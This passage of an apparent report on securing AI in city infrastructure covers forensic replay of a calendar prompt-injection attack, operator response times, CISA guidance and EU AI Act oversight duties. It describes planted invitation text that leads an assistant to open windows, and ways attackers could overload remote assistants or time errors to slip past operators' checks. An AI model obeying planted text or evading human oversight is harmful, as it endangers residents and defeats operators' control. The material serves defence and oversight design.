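In the calendar attack, a log of only the last message and the action would show that the user said thanks and the windows opened. To find the cause, investigators also need each confirmation and every outside text in the conversation, with its sender and the time the assistant read it. This fuller log contains private emails and appointments, so it needs protection too.

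Investigators can then replay the conversation with the devices disconnected, removing one text at a time. If the request to open the windows disappears when one invitation is removed, that invitation probably caused it. Because a model's output can vary between runs, investigators should repeat the test several times. Nassi and colleagues propose a similar comparison before the action takes place. The software runs the user's request with and without the outside text and, if the results differ, checks with the user. This roughly doubles the computation, and the results will differ in many harmless cases, such as when a user asks the assistant to set the heating according to the calendar.

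The model's own explanation can give investigators a first lead. In the robot arm test, the model nearly always mentioned a note that it followed. But it also mentioned notes that it then ignored, so investigators would still need the replay.

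## How fast operators must respond, and what official guidance asks of them

Once investigators have disconnected the devices, they can take an afternoon to replay a conversation and find the planted text. But most city services keep running and getting worse while staff look for the cause. The time staff have depends on how fast the harm grows and how much spare capacity the service has to recover afterwards.

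### A queue at a junction

Suppose 15 cars a minute arrive at a junction whose adaptive signal normally lets up to 18 a minute leave. An attacker sends false vehicle reports that make the signal waste green time, so only 9 cars a minute can leave and the queue grows by 6 cars a minute. Once the operator restores normal control, the queue shrinks by only 3 cars a minute because new cars keep arriving, so the queue from each minute of attack takes two minutes to clear.

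Let $a$ be the arrival rate, $c$ the normal rate of departure, $c'$ the rate under attack and $T$ the response time. The longest queue $Q$, the recovery time $R$ and the total time $W$ that all drivers spend waiting are

$$Q=(a-c')\,T,\qquad R=\frac{Q}{c-a},\qquad W=\tfrac12\,Q\,(T+R).$$

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a busier hour, with 0.28 arrivals a second.

| Response time | Longest queue | Recovery | Total waiting | Recovery in the busier hour |
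|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 cars | 2 minutes | 0.15 car-hours | 6.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 30 cars | 10 minutes | 3.75 car-hours | 33 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 90 cars | 30 minutes | 34 car-hours | 98 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 180 cars | 1 hour | 135 car-hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

If operators take six times as long to respond, drivers' total waiting time is 36 times as long, because the queue is longer and also lasts longer. In the busier hour, 12% more traffic more than triples the recovery time.

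The formula probably understates the harm from a slow response because it ignores a long queue's effect on other streets. At 6.56 metres per vehicle, the spacing assumed in I-SIG, 180 cars in one lane stretch back almost 1.2 kilometres. A queue that long may well block the next junction, even for drivers heading elsewhere.

Recovery time also depends on the fallback. If the operator switches to a fixed timetable that lets 0.27 cars a second leave, the 30-car queue takes 25 minutes to clear instead of 10. If the timetable let only 0.24 cars a second leave, the queue would keep growing, though more slowly, and would not clear until traffic thinned out.

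The five minutes have to cover everything from the start of the attack to the change in the signal's mode. An operator might spend two minutes waiting for the alarm, two looking at the live video and one changing the mode.

### Seconds on a power grid, hours in a water tank

On a power grid, people can be far too slow. When generators supply less power than customers use, their rotating parts slow down and the grid's frequency drops. If nothing counteracts the shortfall, the frequency at first drops by

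$$\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H}$$

hertz per second. Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $\Delta P$ is the missing power as a share of the running generators' capacity. The inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating parts could supply that capacity.

In a hypothetical 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, the frequency drops by 0.5 hertz per second if a manipulated control system disconnects 10% of the generation. If protective equipment starts cutting off customers at 49 hertz, staff have two seconds to act before that happens, which is hardly enough to read an alarm. Automatic reserves therefore have to make up the shortfall, and staff can only deal with what follows.

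Operators usually have much more time to respond when the target is a water tank. If an attacker stops the inflow to a tank with a floor area of 20 square metres while the town draws 100 litres a minute, the level falls by half a centimetre a minute. Two metres of usable water would last almost seven hours, long enough for someone to drive out and check the tank. The same plant may have equipment that needs a faster response, such as a pump that overheats when it runs dry.

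### When a whole fleet asks for help

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, though not an attack, showed how staff can become a bottleneck. It affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledges that a backlog of requests delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

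Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were at some point in the affected area. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and in over 96% of these cases the car then drove on by itself.

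The number of stops doesn't measure how much the dark signals contributed, because it includes stops in ordinary jams and behind other drivers. It is also a poor measure of how bad each stop was. The regulator had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave no durations beyond the two-minute minimum.

A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose ten assistants each answer two requests a minute, so together they can handle 20. If 24 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by four a minute. After 55 minutes, a new request would have 220 others ahead of it and wait 11 minutes. In practice the growth would slow down, because a waiting car doesn't send more requests.

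The city could not easily get through by telephone either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a later hearing and attributed both the slow assistance and the slow hotline to the surge in requests. Some taxis were also blocking other taxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

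Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The company's changes are consistent with his view. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often.

An attacker who made many vehicles uncertain at once might overload the assistants in the same way, without making any vehicle act dangerously. The GateDrain attack did something similar to a server by making nearly every image look uncertain. The blackout setting also needs protection, because anyone who could set it falsely would remove a human check from every car in the region.

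### What the joint guidance asks of operators

CISA and its partner agencies want operators to prepare for such failures before they install AI in operational technology, starting with an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. A city that switches off its vehicle-counting model, for example, needs to know whether the bus-priority system uses the same counts.

Operators should also log each component's inputs and outputs, with timestamps. The agencies want the AI to have its own identity in these logs, separate from those of staff and ordinary machines. Investigators could then see whether the signal planner or an engineer lengthened a green light.

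Operators also need a known good state, or a set of limits on safe behaviour, so that staff can recognise when to restore a system from a backup. These limits can begin as fixed values, such as a maximum green time, and later include detectors for more complicated faults. In CISA's example of a model that recommends maintenance, the detector uses statistical process control, a family of methods that includes the cumulative sum.

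When an AI model only makes recommendations, staff can review them through their existing procedure for approving changes. If it changes control logic itself, the agencies suggest requiring a person to step in at set points, for instance when a value crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. They want operators to limit how much AI actively controls without a person involved, and they advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

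Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and describe in their incident plans how to bypass or replace the AI. They can bypass or replace it only if the supplier allows this, so the agencies recommend contracts that let operators disable AI features. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. An attacker who took over the AI in such a design could still make it give bad advice but would not gain a route to the controllers.

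NSA (2025), summarising the guidance it helped write, advises integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no response times. CISA notes only that timing requirements vary greatly between sectors. Operators therefore have to calculate their own limits, as in the junction example. If a city accepts ten minutes of recovery at that junction, its operators have five minutes to respond, or about a minute and a half in the busier hour. A small town with no staff on duty at night could not meet either limit by hand.

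### From the alarm to restored service

The agencies recommend measures but do not arrange them into a procedure for an attack in progress. The order of the steps below and everything in the last column are this report's synthesis, not official guidance. The example is a traffic signal that receives false vehicle reports.

| Step | What staff do at the junction | Basis in the joint guidance | Added from the attack studies |
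|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm | Compare the reports with the wire loops or live video | Check AI output against alternative sensors | Use a sensor that doesn't share the suspect equipment |
| 2. Isolate | Stop the planner from using the reports | Keep the ability to disable AI features | Cut off the suspect input but leave the computer running |
| 3. Fall back | Switch to the fixed timetable | Return to non-AI control at set thresholds | Do this first if harm grows faster than staff can confirm |
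| 4. Preserve evidence | Copy the messages, logs and model | Keep logs for forensic analysis | Make the copies before any repair |
| 5. Restore | Reload a known good version | Restore from a backup when needed | Close the attacker's route and test before returning control |

Leaving the computer running matters because a restart can erase messages that exist only in its memory. If the computer is attacking other machines, staff can disconnect its network cable without turning it off. Testing before the last handover is especially important after data poisoning because the newest backup may be poisoned too.

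Whether to confirm before falling back is a question of costs. Suppose an unnecessary switch to the timetable costs drivers 3 car-hours. If an attack really is under way, responding after 15 minutes instead of 5 costs 30 car-hours more. With a probability $p$ of an attack, switching at five minutes is the better choice if

$$30\,p>3\,(1-p),$$

which means whenever $p$ is above about 9%. Staff don't have to be sure, or even to think an attack likely. At a water plant where the fallback means cutting off supply to a town, an unnecessary switch would cost far more and the required probability would be much higher.

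### Seventy-two alarms a day

The chance that a single alarm is real is far below even a 9% threshold. In the earlier example of a city with 500 cameras, staff got 72 false alarms a day and one real attack a year, so a given alarm had about a 0.004% chance of being real.

Three alarms an hour, at five minutes each, would keep one person busy a quarter of the time on average, so a real alarm would have about a one in four chance of arriving while that person was checking a false one. But alarms don't arrive evenly. If the first snowfall set off an alarm at every camera, checking them one by one would take almost 42 hours. The requests from Waymo's cars also had a common cause, so staffing for an average day didn't help.

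False alarms also make operators less attentive. A person who has dismissed 26,000 of them since the last attack is likely to dismiss the next alarm too. In its example of a maintenance model, CISA asks that wrong alarms be rare and come with enough context to act on, so that operators don't become fatigued.

Software can do much of the checking before alerting an operator. If it compares each camera alarm with an independent sensor and dismisses 999 out of 1,000 false ones, 26 false alarms a year remain, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 4%. If it dismisses 9,999 out of 10,000, fewer than three a year remain and the chance is 28%, well above the threshold for switching the signal. These figures assume that the comparison never dismisses a real attack and that the two sensors fail independently, but heavy snow can easily disturb both.

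Lämmel, Borgert and colleagues describe a system of staged checks for urban data platforms, which collect readings from sensors across a city. Their account, in the magazine *ERCIM News*, concerns a German research project called KIVEP. The checks work as follows:

1. Software on the network looks for unusual traffic, in a way meant to leave the encryption between the sensors and the platform intact.
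2. The platform verifies that the extracted data are correct.
3. It checks that every required field is present and has the right type and range.
4. It compares the data with an AI forecast and marks large differences.
5. It shows the results to operators, and security measures can start once someone has checked them.

The format check would stop a malformed message but not a plausible report of 30 cars, so the comparison with a forecast has to catch most careful forgeries. The forecast can also drift towards false data, as it did in the slow-poisoning simulation. Lämmel and colleagues call anomaly detection effective and efficient but report no detection rates, false alarms or response times. They also write that such methods can react autonomously, although the system they describe includes a check before any countermeasure. An autonomous system can respond within seconds, but if city staff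 must do the check, the response time depends on who is on duty.

### How attacks change what staff trust

Staff judge alarms and AI answers differently depending on how the system has performed recently, and attackers can exploit this. The calculations so far assume their judgement stays the same. Research on adversarial examples has clearly neglected human factors. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the subject, though they filtered the list automatically before reading and may have missed some.

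Fan and colleagues conclude from other research that a few conspicuous errors make people reluctant to use an AI system again. An attacker who causes many errors may therefore lose influence because staff stop following the system. People check less after a run of correct answers, so one well-timed error can go unnoticed. In their simulations, more frequent attacks were not always more effective, and a few attacks timed to match people's reliance on the system had more influence.

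These simulations involved no human participants, and the result depends on the rules the researchers chose for how trust rises and falls, so it is only a hypothesis about control rooms. It is, however, consistent with simple arithmetic. If staff check one answer in ten at random, a single false answer escapes notice 90% of the time, but ten false answers all escape notice only 35% of the time.

Attacks can still do damage when operators stop trusting the AI. If an attacker wants the AI switched off, obvious errors help achieve that. An attacker could also set off false alarms for weeks so that staff ignore the real one.

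Time pressure makes over-reliance worse. Studies reviewed by Fan and colleagues found that people with tight deadlines tend to follow the AI, while those with more time can verify its suggestions and decide more accurately. A rule that staff must approve every action within ten seconds could therefore lead them to approve actions without checking them. The findings on risk are less consistent. Some studies found people more willing to use AI when errors have serious consequences, yet in surgery or air traffic control people often prefer their own judgement.

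There is less evidence about the loss of manual skill, and CISA cites no experiment to support its warning. The warning is plausible, and operators can easily test it. A city could manually switch one junction to its timetable at a quiet hour each month and record how long it takes. The drill keeps the skill in use and gives the operator a measured response time for the queue formula.

Practice doesn't help operators if the harm arrives within seconds. Staff on the invented grid had two seconds to respond. A car approaching a pedestrian may have less, and a camera pipeline has 33 milliseconds for each picture. Such systems need automatic protection that works without the AI, like the hardware that prevents conflicting green lights. People should then decide when to return control to the AI, because if the system switched back automatically, an attacker could flip it between modes repeatedly.

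### Duties under the EU AI Act

Unlike the joint guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or supplies it under its own name, and some on the deployer, the body that uses it. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which under Annex III include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

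Legislators narrowed this category in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" does not have a safety function. Cooley, a law firm, adds that such AI is exempt from the high-risk duties only if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. An adaptive signal planner sold to shorten queues might therefore be exempt, even though an attacker could use it to jam traffic across a district. The duties would almost certainly apply to a model that confirms a reversible lane is empty before the gates open.

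Article 14 concerns human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the current text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
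- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

The article does not specify how quickly a person must be able to do these things or what counts as a safe state. San Francisco's emergency services, for example, would be unlikely to consider a driverless taxi safe if it stopped in the middle of a junction. For a traffic signal, the provider would need to make the stop button switch the lights to the timetable instead of turning them off.

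Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Its paragraph on attacks, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The paragraph doesn't name sponge attacks or planted text, but it also requires resilience against attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", which seems broad enough to cover both.

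The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. They generally have 15 days from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

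The two-day limit may seldom apply to attacks like those on traffic signals. The definition quoted in the European Commission's draft reporting guidance (2025) requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible, and a traffic jam that clears in an hour is not irreversible and usually not serious. Many utilities also have other reporting duties. If EU law already imposes equivalent duties on a provider, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, reads the draft guidance as applying this exception to critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Other incidents would then go through the sector's own channels.

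The dates of application have changed as well.

| Provision | Subject | Date for critical infrastructure in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2026, with some doubt about its effect |

The wording of the postponement leaves it unclear how much a provider has to report before December 2027. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that legislators deferred the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 15. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its reporting duties apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But those duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those deferred.

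A city may have longer to comply with the other articles. Cooley lists a date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but this date appears to come from a transitional rule for systems already on the market, so it may not apply to a new system that a city buys in 2028.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate after reporting an incident, and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Switching a junction to its timetable does not alter the model, but retraining a poisoned model could destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in. The provider should therefore copy the model and its training data and inform the authorities before retraining.
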